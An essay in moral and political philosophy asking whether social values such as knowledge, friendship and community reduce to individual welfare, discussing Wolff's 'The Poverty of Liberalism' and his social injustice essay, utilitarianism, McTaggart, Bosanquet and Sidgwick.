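# Can social values be reduced to the welfare of separate individuals?

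## The question and the ideas it rests on

Utilitarian moral theories hold that the best action, law or policy is the one that produces the most welfare, and that a group's welfare is the sum of its members' welfare. Critics object that this sum leaves out friendship, mutual understanding and life in a community of equals, because each involves several people at once. In 1968 the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff put this objection in logical form, arguing that nobody can construct these things from separate states of consciousness. A state of consciousness is what an experience is like for the person who has it, whether or not it matches reality.

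A simple example illustrates the dispute. A mother has heard nothing for a year from her son, who lives on another continent. Then she learns from a letter that he is happy. What does she have now that she wanted before the letter came?

She may have wanted relief from worry, which a good forgery or a pill would have given her just as well. She may have wanted him to be happy, in which case she already had what she wanted last month, while she was still lying awake. She may have wanted his happiness and her own peace of mind as two separate things. Or she may have wanted to know that he is happy. Most mothers would probably say they wanted all of these. Relief is a state of her consciousness, and happiness is a state of his. But her knowledge is not clearly a state of either, because she cannot know that he is happy unless he is, and his happiness is not part of what her experience is like.

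### The parts of utilitarianism

How far a case like this threatens utilitarianism depends on which part of the theory we consider. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) divided the theory into three claims. Welfarism is the claim that the goodness of an outcome depends only on how much welfare each individual has in it. Sum-ranking is the claim that this goodness is the sum of the individual amounts. Consequentialism is the claim that people should choose actions by the goodness of their outcomes. A utilitarian also needs to explain what welfare is, since that is what sum-ranking adds up.

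In symbols, let $u_i(x)$ stand for the welfare of person $i$ in outcome $x$. Welfarism requires that if two outcomes have the same list of numbers, $u_1$ to $u_n$, they are equally good. Under sum-ranking, $x$ is better than $y$ when

$$u_1(x) + \dots + u_n(x) > u_1(y) + \dots + u_n(y).$$

One can hold welfarism without sum-ranking. Suppose two people would have welfare levels of 4 and 9 in one outcome, and 6 and 6 in another. A utilitarian prefers the uneven outcome because its total is 13 rather than 12. Someone who ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, a rule that economists commonly use and trace to the philosopher John Rawls, prefers the even one. Both are welfarists because they judge the outcomes only by the two people's welfare.

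Sen and Williams objected to that restriction, which they described as losing information in stages. Welfarism keeps only one quantity for each person in an outcome. Once those quantities are added up, it no longer matters whose was whose, so people count as individuals no more than petrol tanks do in a study of national petrol consumption. A utilitarian can answer that attachments to friends and family do count, because they usually make people happier. Sen and Williams accepted that a person's welfare typically depends on such ties, but objected that utilitarians treat the ties as worthless apart from that effect. They added that Kantian ethics neglects attachments too, so giving up utilitarianism would not by itself solve the problem.

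Accounts of welfare differ on what the numbers measure. Bentham, in *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, a founding work of utilitarianism, held that a thing is in a person's interest when it adds to the sum of his pleasures or reduces the sum of his pains. Isaiah Berlin, in *Utilitarianism* (probably written around 1937), similarly described the usual utilitarian view as holding that the only thing good as an end is pleasure or happiness as a state of somebody's consciousness. Both describe felt welfare, which depends only on a person's states of consciousness. On a wide account, welfare also depends on facts outside a person's consciousness, such as whether a friendship is real.

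Suppose the mother's relief counts as 5 and the son's happiness as 7. In a second version, the letter came from a stranger with the same name as her son. Her own son never wrote, but he happens to be just as happy as the stranger, and her relief feels the same. If welfare depends only on how people feel, the numbers are still 5 and 7, and a welfarist must call the two outcomes equally good. Someone who finds the mistaken version worse can broaden the account of welfare so that relief based on a mix-up is worth less to the mother, perhaps 3. Or they can give up welfarism and hold that the true version is better even though it is better for neither mother nor son. Philosophers who agree that something has gone wrong disagree about which of these very different responses to choose.

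Adding up people's welfare is harder when one person's welfare depends on another's. If a mother's happiness depends on her son's, his happiness may be counted twice, once through him and once through her. Berlin raised a more basic doubt when he asked what, if anything, it means to call X happier than Y and Z together, since nobody feels that combined happiness. Whether social values can be reduced to individual welfare has little bearing on consequentialism, because someone who thinks that mutual knowledge is good in itself can still hold that everyone should produce as much of it as possible.

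### Three kinds of individualism

Bentham held that the good of a community is nothing over and above the good of its members. He called the community a "fictitious body" that consists of individual persons, and said its interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it".

Bentham's argument combines a claim about what exists with a claim about what counts. Even if a village is nothing besides its villagers, its interest need not be the sum of theirs. It might be the interest of the worst-off villager, or it might depend partly on whether the villagers trust one another. Neither view requires the village to exist apart from its villagers. To reach his conclusion, Bentham also needed the premise that nothing about the villagers matters except the total of their pleasures minus their pains.

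Social scientists have made the same slide under the name of methodological individualism, which was originally a doctrine about explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the economist Joseph Schumpeter coined the phrase in 1908 and the sociologist Max Weber developed the idea. On this approach, a researcher explains a social event by showing how it results from the actions of individuals, and explains those actions by the beliefs and aims behind them. Weber focused on individuals because a researcher can understand an action by grasping its motive, and only individuals have motives. He warned that it would be "a tremendous misunderstanding" to read an individualistic system of values into such a method.

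The claim that only individuals exist became entangled with this rule in the middle of the century. Karl Popper kept the rule but denied that understanding motives has any special role in social science, so he could not justify the rule as Weber had. Critics concluded that it now depended on a belief about what exists. Popper's student J. W. N. Watkins encouraged them by writing that individual people are the "ultimate constituents" of the social world.

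Lukes (1968), in *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered*, distinguished these ideas. He considered it a truism that society consists of people, but thought it false that individuals exist independently of groups and institutions, since we can speak of soldiers only because we can speak of armies. He also described a doctrine he called social individualism, which holds that the end of society is the good of individuals, and he found it ambiguous. It may mean that people set up institutions to serve ends they already had, which is a version of the explanatory method. It may also mean that institutions do serve individual ends, or that they ought to, and Lukes held that neither of these claims has any logical connection with the method.

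Individualism about value, the thesis that all value is value in or for individuals, differs slightly from Lukes's "ought". Institutions might serve individual ends perfectly even though some of those ends, like the mother's wish to know, concern more than one mind. The phrase "in or for" also covers a disagreement, since value *in* individuals suggests something each person has separately, like pleasure, while value *for* individuals could include a real friendship, which benefits each friend but exists only between them.

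A person can believe that only individuals exist and still reject individualism about value. In the earlier example, two people have either 6 each or 4 and 9. Someone might think the even outcome is better in one respect just because it is even, even if the evenness is good for neither person. That view may be mistaken, but it involves only two people and a relation between their shares, so it does not contradict the claim that only individuals exist. It is just as coherent to think that nations are real agents but that nothing matters except what happens to the people who live in them.

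Wolff came close to the first of these positions. In "The Concept of Social Injustice", an old paper that he put on his blog late in life, Wolff (2022) agreed with the individualists about what exists, and considered the sociologist Émile Durkheim's "collective tendencies" no better than superstitions. Yet he denied that social injustice is merely a large number of separate injustices. He imagined a union official who turns away two qualified applicants, one because he is Black and the other because the official has a feud with his father. The two injustices have the same form. But the official rejects the Black applicant as a member of a group, others repeatedly do the same, and the victims come to see themselves as others see them. Wolff held that the group is real because people treat it as real and adjust their behaviour to it, and that this involves no collective mind.

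The example supports the view that an injustice can depend on how individuals are related to one another. It is weaker evidence against individualism about value, because a defender can reply that everything bad in it is bad for particular Black workers, who lose jobs and self-respect. Wolff's opponent concludes that every injustice is an individual one because society is only an aggregate of individuals, but that inference needs a separate argument.

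### Truth functions and supervenience

Anyone who denies that a value reduces to individual states has to say what would count as reducing it. Wolff's test comes from elementary logic. The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Truth-functional connectives* gives the standard definition, under which a connective is truth-functional if the truth or falsity of the sentences it applies to determines the truth or falsity of the whole. "And", "or" and "not" are all truth-functional.

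| The mother is happy | The son is happy | The mother is happy *and* the son is happy | The mother is happy *or* the son is happy | The mother is *not* happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

A reader with the two left-hand columns can fill in the rest without learning anything more about either person. Schnieder (2011), in *A Logic for 'Because'*, adds that such a compound is true or false *because of* the truth or falsity of its parts. The joint happiness of mother and son is therefore an easy object for a utilitarian to accommodate, since nothing is missing once the two separate facts are in place. (Someone might still value the pair at more than the two added together, but that would be a problem about addition.)

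With "because", however, the truth of the clauses does not settle the truth of the whole sentence. Schnieder points out that "Kennedy died because he was shot" is true and "Kennedy died because Chernobyl exploded" is false, although every clause in both is true. Similarly, both clauses of "the mother is relieved because her son is happy" may be true, but the sentence is false if her relief comes from a tax refund.

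"Knows that" fails the test as well. Occidental College's *Truth-functional vs. Non-truth-functional Operators* illustrates this with two truths, that grass is green and that a ski magazine ranked a certain resort first in 2016. Someone who believes the first may or may not believe the second. Knowledge differs from belief in that the mother can't know that her son is happy if he is unhappy, but if he is happy, she still may or may not know it. This result covers only the phrase "knows that", and leaves open whether some other pair of facts, one about her mind and one about his, could together amount to her knowing. Much of Wolff's case depends on that harder question.

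Supervenience is a looser relation than truth-functional combination. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first cannot differ unless the second does. A lucky match between the two sets is not enough, because a difference in the first alone must be impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a perfect forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule. The copy and the original cannot differ in their arrangement of colours, so that arrangement supervenes on the physical make-up of the canvas, but authorship does not, because different people painted them. All sides agree that reduction requires supervenience, but supervenience may not be enough for reduction. If reducing one property to another means showing that they are identical, one can supervene on the other without being reducible to it. Showing that supervenience holds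 also does not explain why it holds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats the philosopher Simon Blackburn's remark that the reason why it holds is usually the interesting thing.

Whether social values supervene on facts about individuals depends largely on which facts are included. That one person is taller than another supervenes on their two heights, which a doctor could measure separately, but no separate examination of two people would reveal that they are standing two metres apart. Almost anyone can agree that the value of a friendship supervenes on *all* the facts about the friends, including their relations to each other and to the world. The contested claim is that it supervenes on their states of consciousness, taken one person at a time. So a philosopher may reject every truth-functional reduction of friendship and still hold that its value never differs without some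 difference in or between individuals.

### What people care about and what is good

An object of interest is whatever a person wants, fears or cares about, whether or not it is good. If Wolff is right that the mother wants something no pair of separate states could supply, we have learned something about an object of interest, but not yet about goodness. A stalker may want his victim to know that he is watching. His wish involves two minds, as the mother's does, but nobody thinks fulfilling it is valuable for that reason.

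Sen and Williams give examples in which a thing's value may not match the strength of the desire for it. Mr A does not want to read a certain book, and wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it, but the stronger wish need not carry more moral weight. A person under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience that would teach her to want it, but freedom may still be valuable. They also consider a compromise, on which a thing has value only if somebody desires it, but the strength of the desire does not measure the value. The difficulty is that a thing could then be highly valuable as long as somebody wanted it very slightly, and suddenly worthless once that desire was gone.

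Bentham blurs the distinction in his opening lines, where he writes that pain and pleasure both "point out what we ought to do" and "determine what we shall do". If people want things other than pleasure and the absence of pain, he was wrong about what moves them, but he could still be right about what they ought to pursue. A utilitarian of his kind can grant that the mother wants to know, and even that her wish cannot be reduced, and still hold that the good in the case is her relief plus his happiness.

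A utilitarian who defines welfare as people getting what they prefer, one of the definitions Sen and Williams list, cannot give that reply. If the mother's life goes better when she gets what she wants, and she wants to know that her son is happy, then her welfare depends on his being happy as well as on how she feels. Wolff's point about wanting therefore directly affects the individual welfare figures that the utilitarian adds up. Bentham counted only pleasures and pains, so using the same point against him requires a further premise that links what people want to what is good.

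## Wolff's argument from interpersonal and social values

Wolff made his case in "Community", the last of five essays in *The Poverty of Liberalism* (1968). He wanted to show that there is a public good distinct from the sum of people's private goods, without reviving the totalitarian theories that had often accompanied that idea. Kirkus Reviews (1968) judged the essay the best in the book and listed its main concepts as interest, private value, interpersonal value and social value. This account paraphrases the chapter from secondary sources, and the examples are not Wolff's.

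### From private to social values

Wolff starts by defining a value as anything that someone takes an interest in, so calling something a value doesn't imply approval. Ralph Barton Perry, an American philosopher of an earlier generation, also tied value to interest. In *Social Organization*, he gave two examples of one person taking an interest in another person's interest: a mother wants to satisfy her child's hunger, and someone committing genocide wants to starve the child.

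A simple private value is an object of interest that consists in one person's state of consciousness. Examples are the mother's relief when the letter arrives and the pleasure a guest takes in a party. The guest's pleasure qualifies even though a party needs other people, because the pleasure is the guest's alone.

A compound private value is a truth-functional combination of simple ones. Let $p$ stand for "the mother is happy" and $q$ for "the son is happy". The mother may want $p \land q$, which is true when both of them are happy. Someone with a grudge against the son may want $p \land \lnot q$, that she is happy and he is not. A relative who thinks it unfair for either to be happy without the other may want

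$$(p \land q) \lor (\lnot p \land \lnot q),$$

which is true when they are both happy or both unhappy. Anyone who knew whether the mother was happy and whether the son was happy could work out which of these wishes had come true. Private values therefore have room for kindness, spite and even a rough kind of equality. Wolff's complaint about liberals is not that they think everyone is selfish, since a mother who would give up her own happiness for her son's still wants something private in his sense.

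An interpersonal value relates one person's mind to another's. The mother wants to know that her son is happy, which we can write as $K_m q$. As the previous section showed, the truth of $p$ and $q$ does not settle whether $K_m q$ is true. Wolff concluded that no combination of separate states will give her what she wants, but whether some richer pair of states could do so is a further logical question. If her son were miserable, she might still rather know, even though knowing would make her feel worse.

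For a social value, the awareness has to run in both directions. Suppose the mother hears about her son from a neighbour, and the son has no idea that she has heard. She has the knowledge she wanted, but the two of them share nothing yet. Then she telephones. Now he knows that she knows he is happy, and she can hear that he knows it:

$$K_m q, \qquad K_s K_m q, \qquad K_m K_s K_m q.$$

Perry made the same distinction in his account of communication. For two people to communicate about the sun, he wrote, both must know of it, and each must also know that the other does.

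The classification works just as well for hostile wishes. Imagine a politician who has beaten a rival he hates.

| Kind of value | What it consists in | Friendly example | Hostile example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple private | One person's state of consciousness | The mother feels relief | The winner feels triumph |
| Compound private | A truth-functional combination of such states | The mother is happy and the son is happy | The winner is happy and the rival is not |
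| Interpersonal | One mind's relation to another | The mother knows that the son is happy | The winner knows that the rival is miserable |
| Social | Two or more people's awareness of one another's awareness | Mother and son share the news by telephone | Each knows that the other knows the winner is gloating |

A gloating election winner usually wants more than for his rival to know he has lost, even if he says that is all he wants. That wish alone would concern only the rival's mind and the vote count. The winner also wants the rival to know that he is watching, and he wants to see that the rival knows it. This is a social value in Wolff's sense, even though the rival dreads it. On a larger scale, Perry pointed out that enemies set up intelligence agencies to understand each other so that they can do more harm. Mutual understanding can therefore be an object of interest, and even an irreducible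 one, without being good.

The classification does not cover everything people care about. An astronomer may want to know whether a comet will return. She wants more than a particular feeling, since a false belief could produce the same one, and her wish involves no second mind. If knowing about a comet is more than a state of consciousness, then the mother's wish is hard to reduce partly because it is a wish for knowledge, which need not involve other people. The telephone call is better evidence for Wolff's conclusion about *social* life, because mother and son each want the other's awareness from it.

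### The charge against Mill

Wolff held that utilitarians, and liberals in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, recognise only private values, both simple and compound. Mill, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, argued in *On Liberty* that society may restrict a person's conduct only to prevent harm to others.

The reasoning is short for a utilitarian like Bentham. Each pleasure or pain he counts belongs to one person. Adding amounts is not strictly truth-functional, since it uses quantities instead of truth and falsity, but each person's separate state likewise determines the total. The mother's knowledge counts only for the relief it brings her, and her telephone call counts only for the pleasure it gives the two people talking.

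Wolff thought the same assumption shaped the liberal picture of society. If every good is a state of one person or a combination of such states, other people matter to me only because they cause my satisfactions, obstruct them, or have satisfactions of their own that I may want to promote. My relation to them is never part of what I want. The task of politics is then to keep people from obstructing one another and to produce as much satisfaction as possible.

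In the essay on liberty, Wolff started from Mill's writings on liberty and political economy and argued that American liberals and conservatives often shared principles and disagreed about facts. For example, two people may both want the economic policy that does most for individual welfare and disagree only about whether government intervention would achieve it. Wolff thought the liberals dominated political debate because they had usually been right about the facts. He wanted to question the shared principles, and in "Community" he tried to develop an alternative.

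Kirkus Reviews described the book's central thesis as a complaint that "collectivist sociology" had been laid over "individualist liberal political philosophy", harming both social criticism and clear thinking. The reviewer found this thesis rather contrived, though philosophically interesting. Wolff may have had in mind, for example, a liberal of the 1960s who explained a teenager's crimes by his family, class and neighbourhood, then judged a remedy by adding up the separate benefits to the teenager and each of his neighbours. Such a liberal would rely heavily on the relations between these people to explain the crimes but ignore them when judging the remedy.

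This argument is harder to make against Mill than against Bentham. In his *Utilitarianism*, Mill described a natural desire to be in unity with our fellow creatures and thought it gave utilitarian morality a firm foundation. He also held that people can want music, health or virtue as *parts* of their happiness, and not merely as means to it. Presumably he could say the same about knowing that one's son is happy, or about living among equals.

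But Mill also defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and it is difficult to see how a relation between two people could be part of a pleasure. If he kept to that definition, the mother's knowledge would have value only through somebody's feelings, as Wolff charged. If he counted her knowledge itself as part of her happiness, he would avoid the charge, but her happiness would no longer be a private value, because it would depend on her son's mind as well as her own.

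### Three kinds of community

Two strangers who catch each other's eye on a train each know that the other has noticed them, but they hardly form a community. Wolff was interested in the kinds of reciprocal awareness that might hold a society together, and he distinguished affective, productive and rational community.

In an affective community, people share a culture, know that they share it, and feel at home with one another as a result. Perry similarly distinguished having the same memories from having common memories, which people also exchange and recognise in one another. He compared isolated spectators of an eclipse with a crowd who see both the eclipse and one another watching it. Suppose the isolated spectators felt as much awe as the crowd. Someone who would still rather have been in the crowd wants something besides awe, and Wolff argues that a theory limited to private values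 cannot include it.

People form a productive community when they make or do something together, and each is aware of what the others contribute and knows that they are aware of her contribution. The players in a string quartet continually adjust to one another, and each knows that the others are adjusting to her. If they recorded their parts in separate studios, an engineer might combine them into a recording that sounds the same to listeners. A felt-welfare utilitarian would count the listeners' pleasure and whatever enjoyment each player had in her studio. But many musicians would say that playing together was what they came for, and that they had missed it. Affective community requires no joint task. The members of a congregation, for example, can feel at home with one another while they sit in silence.

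In a rational community, equals deliberate about their common ends and act on what they decide, whereas the musicians in the quartet may be playing a piece that their manager chose. Suppose a town must decide how to deal with a polluted river. Each resident could mark a preference on a form for a clerk to count. Or the residents could meet, hear one another's reasons, change their minds and settle on a plan that they all regard as theirs. Even if both methods produced the same plan, Wolff would say that the meeting gave the residents something more, because they had governed themselves together as equals. A utilitarian can also prefer the meeting, but only because it leads to better plans or makes people feel better.

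Perry's remarks on the word "we" help show what the counting method leaves out. If all Americans gathered in one place, he wrote, and everyone friendly to freedom said "aye", each "aye" would mean "I". To say "we" is to speak for others, which he thought a person may do only if they share the opinion and consent to his expressing it for them. He thought this idea goes wrong when people imagine a greater being with a will of its own, suppose that the ruler expresses that will, and treat forced obedience as agreement. Wolff had to avoid all three fictions to keep his public good from becoming an excuse for tyranny. His account of rational community avoids them because it requires only individual people who deliberate freely and as equals. If a ruler forces everyone to accept the plan for the river, the townspeople do not form a rational community, even though the plan is official policy.

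Wolff's argument does not show that community is always good. A lynch mob may have a shared culture and a strong sense of belonging, and a gang of forgers may work together as attentively as a quartet. Rational community is harder to corrupt because its members must treat one another as equals, but they could still agree to rob another town. Wolff's classification shows that people can want community for itself, and that the community they want is not a set of separate experiences. He did not fully work out the moral argument he still needed to show that they are right to want it.

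### Injustice to a group

In his essay on social injustice, Wolff takes up the same dispute by asking whether a whole people can suffer an injustice. He opens with two extreme answers. The individualist holds that only particular people act or suffer, so talk of Black suffering is shorthand for the suffering of particular Black men and women. Wolff places Durkheim at the other extreme.

Durkheim had argued from suicide statistics that collective tendencies are "forces as real as cosmic forces". When the number of deaths in a country hardly changes from year to year, we explain this by lasting conditions such as climate and soil. The number of suicides is even steadier, he claimed, so it too must depend on forces outside individuals. He reasoned that these forces must be moral, since suicide is a moral act, and so must come from society, the only moral order in the world besides individual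 people.

Wolff rejected this conclusion without refuting it, but the argument from steadiness has a simple reply. If a million people each toss a fair coin every year, the number of heads will nearly always fall within about a thousand of 500,000, although no force acts on the crowd as a whole. Steady totals show that the conditions affecting individuals are fairly constant, not that society is a separate thing acting on them.

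Wolff wrote that he sympathized morally and politically with people who speak of collective suffering, but "my philosophical reason tells me that the individualist is right". He therefore had to explain how some talk of social injustice could be true without Durkheim's forces. Like Durkheim, he looked to statistics, because nobody can learn from personal acquaintance how jobs or income are distributed in a country of millions.

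He took unemployment as his main example. Suppose that the rate is unusually high among Black workers, and that this is unjust. Black workers who have jobs are not suffering from unemployment, so the victims must be those without work. But an unemployed man suffers the lack of a job, not the difference between two unemployment rates, just as an American woman who loses her baby through poor medical care does not experience the gap in infant mortality between the United States and Sweden. Individual injustices may produce the disparity, but that does not make it a further injustice that somebody suffers.

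Another difficulty is that statisticians can divide a population in endless ways. Wolff compared a young Black man from Harlem, who left school and drifts between welfare and badly paid work, with a white lawyer's son who lacks ambition and becomes a postman. Neither chose the family and surroundings that shaped him. Researchers might even find that sons from families like the lawyer's often end up in lower-paid jobs than their fathers. Yet Wolff thought that only the Black man's life was a clear case of social injustice, and that it would be odd to demand a public programme for the postman. He attributed the difference to Black Americans being a real social group that has suffered injustice as a group. He decided that the history of slavery and discrimination did not explain it, because that history bears on who should pay compensation, not on who has a right to it.

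The union official described earlier turns away his enemy's son because of a particular quarrel, and this would be true even if a survey found that unions generally reject the sons of their officials' enemies. He turns away the Black applicant because the man is Black, and would have turned away any other Black man in his place. Wolff called this a generalised motive. When many officials repeatedly act on it, they reject the whole group, although each decision affects one applicant.

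Wolff used the example of women in universities to show how victims come to see themselves as others do. These women had heard that appointments depended on merit, and they found it hard not to take a discriminatory rejection as a true measure of their worth. He concluded that social injustice is injustice done to a real social group because of its group characteristics.

Wolff thought that patterns of discrimination can become institutional and continue after many individuals have lost the original motive, though they are much easier to remove once the motive has gone. He also thought that a man who works in a discriminatory university bears some responsibility for its injustice even if he despises discrimination. On his account, stopping individual acts of discrimination would not be enough, because the group would still have a damaging identity that others had given it. Wolff saw changing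 that identity as one of the main purposes of affirmative action. He suggested that members of a despised group might first have to celebrate their identity before they could let it dissolve and think of themselves simply as persons.

### Whether the two texts fit together

Wolff probably wrote the essay a few years after the book, so his concession to the individualist may be a second thought. In the essay he mentions a nation of 210 million people, a figure the United States reached in the early 1970s, and describes affirmative action as the current controversy. When he posted it in October 2022, however, he guessed that it was at least 55 years old, which would make it slightly earlier than the book.

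The concession does not require him to give up social values. When the mother telephones her son, there are only two minds, but they want something neither could have alone. In the essay, the individualist moves from separate people to separate injustices. The book opposes the same kind of step, from separate people to separate goods. Some later philosophers, including Charles Taylor, have also argued for irreducible social goods without positing a collective mind.

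In the book, Wolff had valued the reciprocal awareness that makes people feel at home in an affective community. The essay gives an example in which such awareness does harm. Employers treat Black workers as alike, the workers know how employers see them, and they come to see themselves in the same terms, which leads some of them to think less of themselves.

But the texts use "social" in slightly different senses. Wolff recalled that when his wife was a graduate student at Harvard, the English department gave no teaching assistantships to women, a policy she discovered only many years later. By his definition this was a social injustice, because the department rejected her as a woman. But since she didn't know the reason at the time, she and the department lacked the reciprocal awareness that a social value requires. A group may need such awareness to exist, as Wolff thought, but an injustice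 against one of its members can occur without it.

It is harder to reconcile Wolff's argument with his description of society as a "mutual illusion" and of social roles as merely "the summation" of people's expectations and habits. In the book, people achieve reciprocal awareness when they really know one another, and an illusion is an odd model for that. "Summation" also sounds like the reduction he had rejected. The better reading is probably that roles consist only of people's expectations. A teacher's expectations about her students include expectations about what they expect of her, so listing each person's habits separately would leave out how they fit together. On that reading, Wolff can agree with the individualist about what society is made of without agreeing that its value is a sum of private values.

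Raymond Geuss, a political philosopher who studied at Columbia when Wolff taught there, thought that Wolff remained partly within liberalism. Wolff was an anarchist who held that nobody has a moral duty to obey even a legitimate government. In a review of Geuss's memoir, *Not Thinking like a Liberal*, Piercey (2023) reports that Geuss traced this view to "narrow Kantian ideas about the moral". A reader commenting on Wolff (2022), a blog post about the memoir, quotes Geuss as calling Wolff "something very much like a liberal" on individual autonomy. In the post, Wolff said that his scepticism about liberalism was already well settled when he first criticised Rawls in the 1960s.

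Both descriptions can be right. The members of a rational community are individuals who think for themselves and consent to what they do together, so Wolff keeps the independent person of liberal theory. But he changes the account of what such a person can want, so that governing together with equals can be a goal in itself. We don't know how he meant to settle the general dispute between individualists and collectivists, because just as he returns to it, the manuscript breaks off in the middle of a sentence about what "the liberal individualist undermines".

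## The view that only states of consciousness have value

The Cambridge philosopher McTaggart (1908) argued in *The Individualism of Value* that every good belongs to an individual conscious being, and that a society has no value beyond that of its members. If he was right, the mother and son may want something that involves them both, but any good they get from it consists of one good in her and another in him.

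### McTaggart's argument

Unlike Bentham, who claimed that communities are fictions, McTaggart believed that everything that exists forms a single unity, as real as its parts. But he thought that goodness does not share that unity. He pointed out that we can call one town more drunken than another, although no town can get drunk. We mean that its inhabitants drink more, in total or on average. He thought that people could call the universe good or bad only in the same loose way.

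McTaggart's argument rests on the premise that only conscious beings and their states are good or bad in themselves. He observed that almost everyone who tries to say what is good names pleasure, virtue or self-realisation, and that only a conscious being can have any of these. But he did not think he could prove the premise. The philosopher G. E. Moore rejected it. He imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and judged that it was better for the beautiful one to exist. McTaggart granted that knowing about the beautiful world without seeing it might have a little value. He was certain that its beauty would have none if nobody ever knew of it, but he admitted that he had no more of an argument than Moore did.

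He then turned to relations. Suppose that Ann and Ben love each other. The relation between them is not a conscious being, so by the premise it can be good only if it is a conscious state. It can't be a state of Ann alone, because then it would not connect her to Ben. They can't share one state, because two people can have similar states but never the same one. If each has a separate state, there are two states and still no relation. It is certainly not a state of some third person. McTaggart concluded that the relation itself is not good, but that Ann's state in loving Ben and Ben's state in loving Ann are. There are therefore two goods, though only one relation.

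Moore had argued that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. McTaggart accepted that this could happen within one person's state, so that a listener's grief and her pleasure in a requiem might be worth more together than apart. But he thought it impossible across two people, because he held that only conscious beings and their states have value. If a mother's relief is worth 5 and her son's happiness 7, the two together are worth exactly 12. Any additional value would have to belong to a conscious being or its state, and the mother's and son's have already been counted.

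On this account, society has value only as a means. If a person is right to sacrifice himself for his country, that is because other individuals gain more than he loses. McTaggart thought this view was compatible with socialism, provided that socialists promise better lives for individual citizens. But he scorned reverence for the State for its own sake. He wrote that it would make more sense to worship a crocodile, which is at least conscious, whereas the State, like a sewage pipe, has value only as a means.

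McTaggart added that a being's state can have value without the being knowing it. A kitten's happiness is good although the kitten does not judge itself to be happy, and a lover's state can be good even if he does not know that what he feels is love. A man who acts selfishly is in a bad state even if he does not recognise selfishness as a vice and nobody ever notices.

The argument is weak where it describes Ann's state as being one of the terms of the relation. Suppose a swindler has invented Ben, and Ann writes loving letters to a man who does not exist. She feels just what a real lover feels. If her state is as good as a real lover's, then only the feeling counts, and it is hard to see how being loved could be good in itself, since a person can be loved in secret for years without any effect on their experience. If her state is less good, its value depends on facts about somebody else.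 McTaggart did not choose between these readings, though he remarked in an aside that false beliefs might be less valuable than true ones.

### Bosanquet's reply

The British idealist Bernard Bosanquet answered McTaggart a few years later in one of his Gifford Lectures, *Individuality as the Logical Criterion of Value*. He agreed that everything valuable lies within conscious experience, but denied that each conscious state has a separate value that we could work out first and then add to the others. A critic who scored each line of *King Lear* separately and added up the scores would learn little about how good the play is, because a line that only repeats the word "never" is worth almost nothing until we know who is speaking and why.

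Bosanquet thought that states of consciousness get their value in a similar way. To value a true thought is to value its place in a much larger body of experience. A person's states also belong together as parts of one life, and Bosanquet saw no reason to limit such wholes to one person. In his view, if a man can treat his pleasures today and next year as parts of a single whole, he and his wife can treat their pleasures that way too. Bosanquet described social life as that of "one mind in a number of bodies", and gave any fairly harmonious household as an example. Each member experiences the household differently, but their experiences fit together, and none is complete without the others.

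He also called McTaggart's point about unrecognised value a concession "of enormous importance". If a person can be in a valuable state without knowing it, he reasoned, the state's value need not be part of what the person immediately feels, and may come from some wider standard. McTaggart has a good answer, which is that the kitten feels its happiness without thinking about it, and the feeling may be what is good.

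Bosanquet was more plausible when he said that we cannot separate a state from its object. The mother is glad *that her son is happy*, and without him we would be describing only a pleasant warmth. But in the version of the story where the letter comes from a stranger with the same name, she is also glad that her own son is happy. Bosanquet therefore also has to claim that it matters how her thought is connected to her son, which a believer in felt welfare denies.

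Wolff would not have accepted all of Bosanquet's argument, because he wanted a public good without a collective mind. Bosanquet also held that a scholar's loyal servant shares in the value of the scholar's work. He added that this does not excuse the particular wrongs of slavery. But his view makes it easier to call a household excellent while the servant is miserable, whereas McTaggart would have first asked what the servant's own life was like.

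McTaggart and Bosanquet also disagreed about whether people can argue about ultimate values. McTaggart thought people could only accept or reject them. Bosanquet replied that we sometimes tell a man he is not really enjoying himself, and he sees that this is true and does something else. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian whom both of them discussed, had already tried to argue that only happiness is ultimately good.

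### Sidgwick's case for happiness

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick argued against people who think that knowledge, freedom or virtue is good apart from any pleasure it brings. He began by distinguishing things that they tend to treat as one. When a mother is glad to know that her son is happy, there is her gladness, her passing thought that he is happy, and the relation between that thought and her son that makes it knowledge. Sidgwick considered the passing thought, taken by itself, neither good nor bad. So anyone who thinks her knowledge is good, apart from her gladness and its later effects, must think that the relation is good.

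Sidgwick admitted that people want such relations. A man may prefer knowing the truth to half believing a comforting fiction, even if he expects the truth to hurt more and to bring him no benefit later. Sidgwick showed that this man wants something other than an experience. If the man discovers years later that what he took for the truth was false, he will think he made a mistake. But if he had only been choosing between two experiences, the discovery could not make his choice unreasonable, because he got the experience he chose. Sidgwick said much the same about someone who prefers freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude because he hates the relation between his will and a master's. That relation, like the mother's knowledge, involves two minds.

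Sidgwick also thought that conscious desire aims at things outside the self more often than not, so he accepted the core of Wolff's claim about what people want long before Wolff made it. But he denied that relations to such things are good in themselves.

Sidgwick appealed mainly to reflection. He thought that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrowed from Bishop Butler, we can justify the importance of knowledge or freedom only by what it contributes to somebody's happiness. Without the consciousness that accompanies them, he thought, knowledge and freedom seem no more worth having than a rock that nobody will ever come across.

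Sidgwick's test shows at most that the mother's connection to her son is worthless when neither of them feels anything. The connection might still add value when there is feeling. Suppose the mother's gladness alone is worth 5 and the connection alone is worth nothing. Together they might be worth 8, just as a frame that nobody would hang empty can improve a picture.

He also appealed to common opinion. People value knowledge most when it has proved fruitful, he said, and both sides in the dispute over vivisection generally argued in utilitarian terms. He thought it paradoxical to suppose that people would still praise a form of freedom or social order if they were certain it did nothing for general happiness. But knowledge and freedom usually do make people happier, so we would expect people to praise them more when they increase happiness, even if they were also good in themselves. To decide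 the matter, we need cases in which such goods and happiness don't go together, such as the stranger's letter, and there common opinion seems to go against him.

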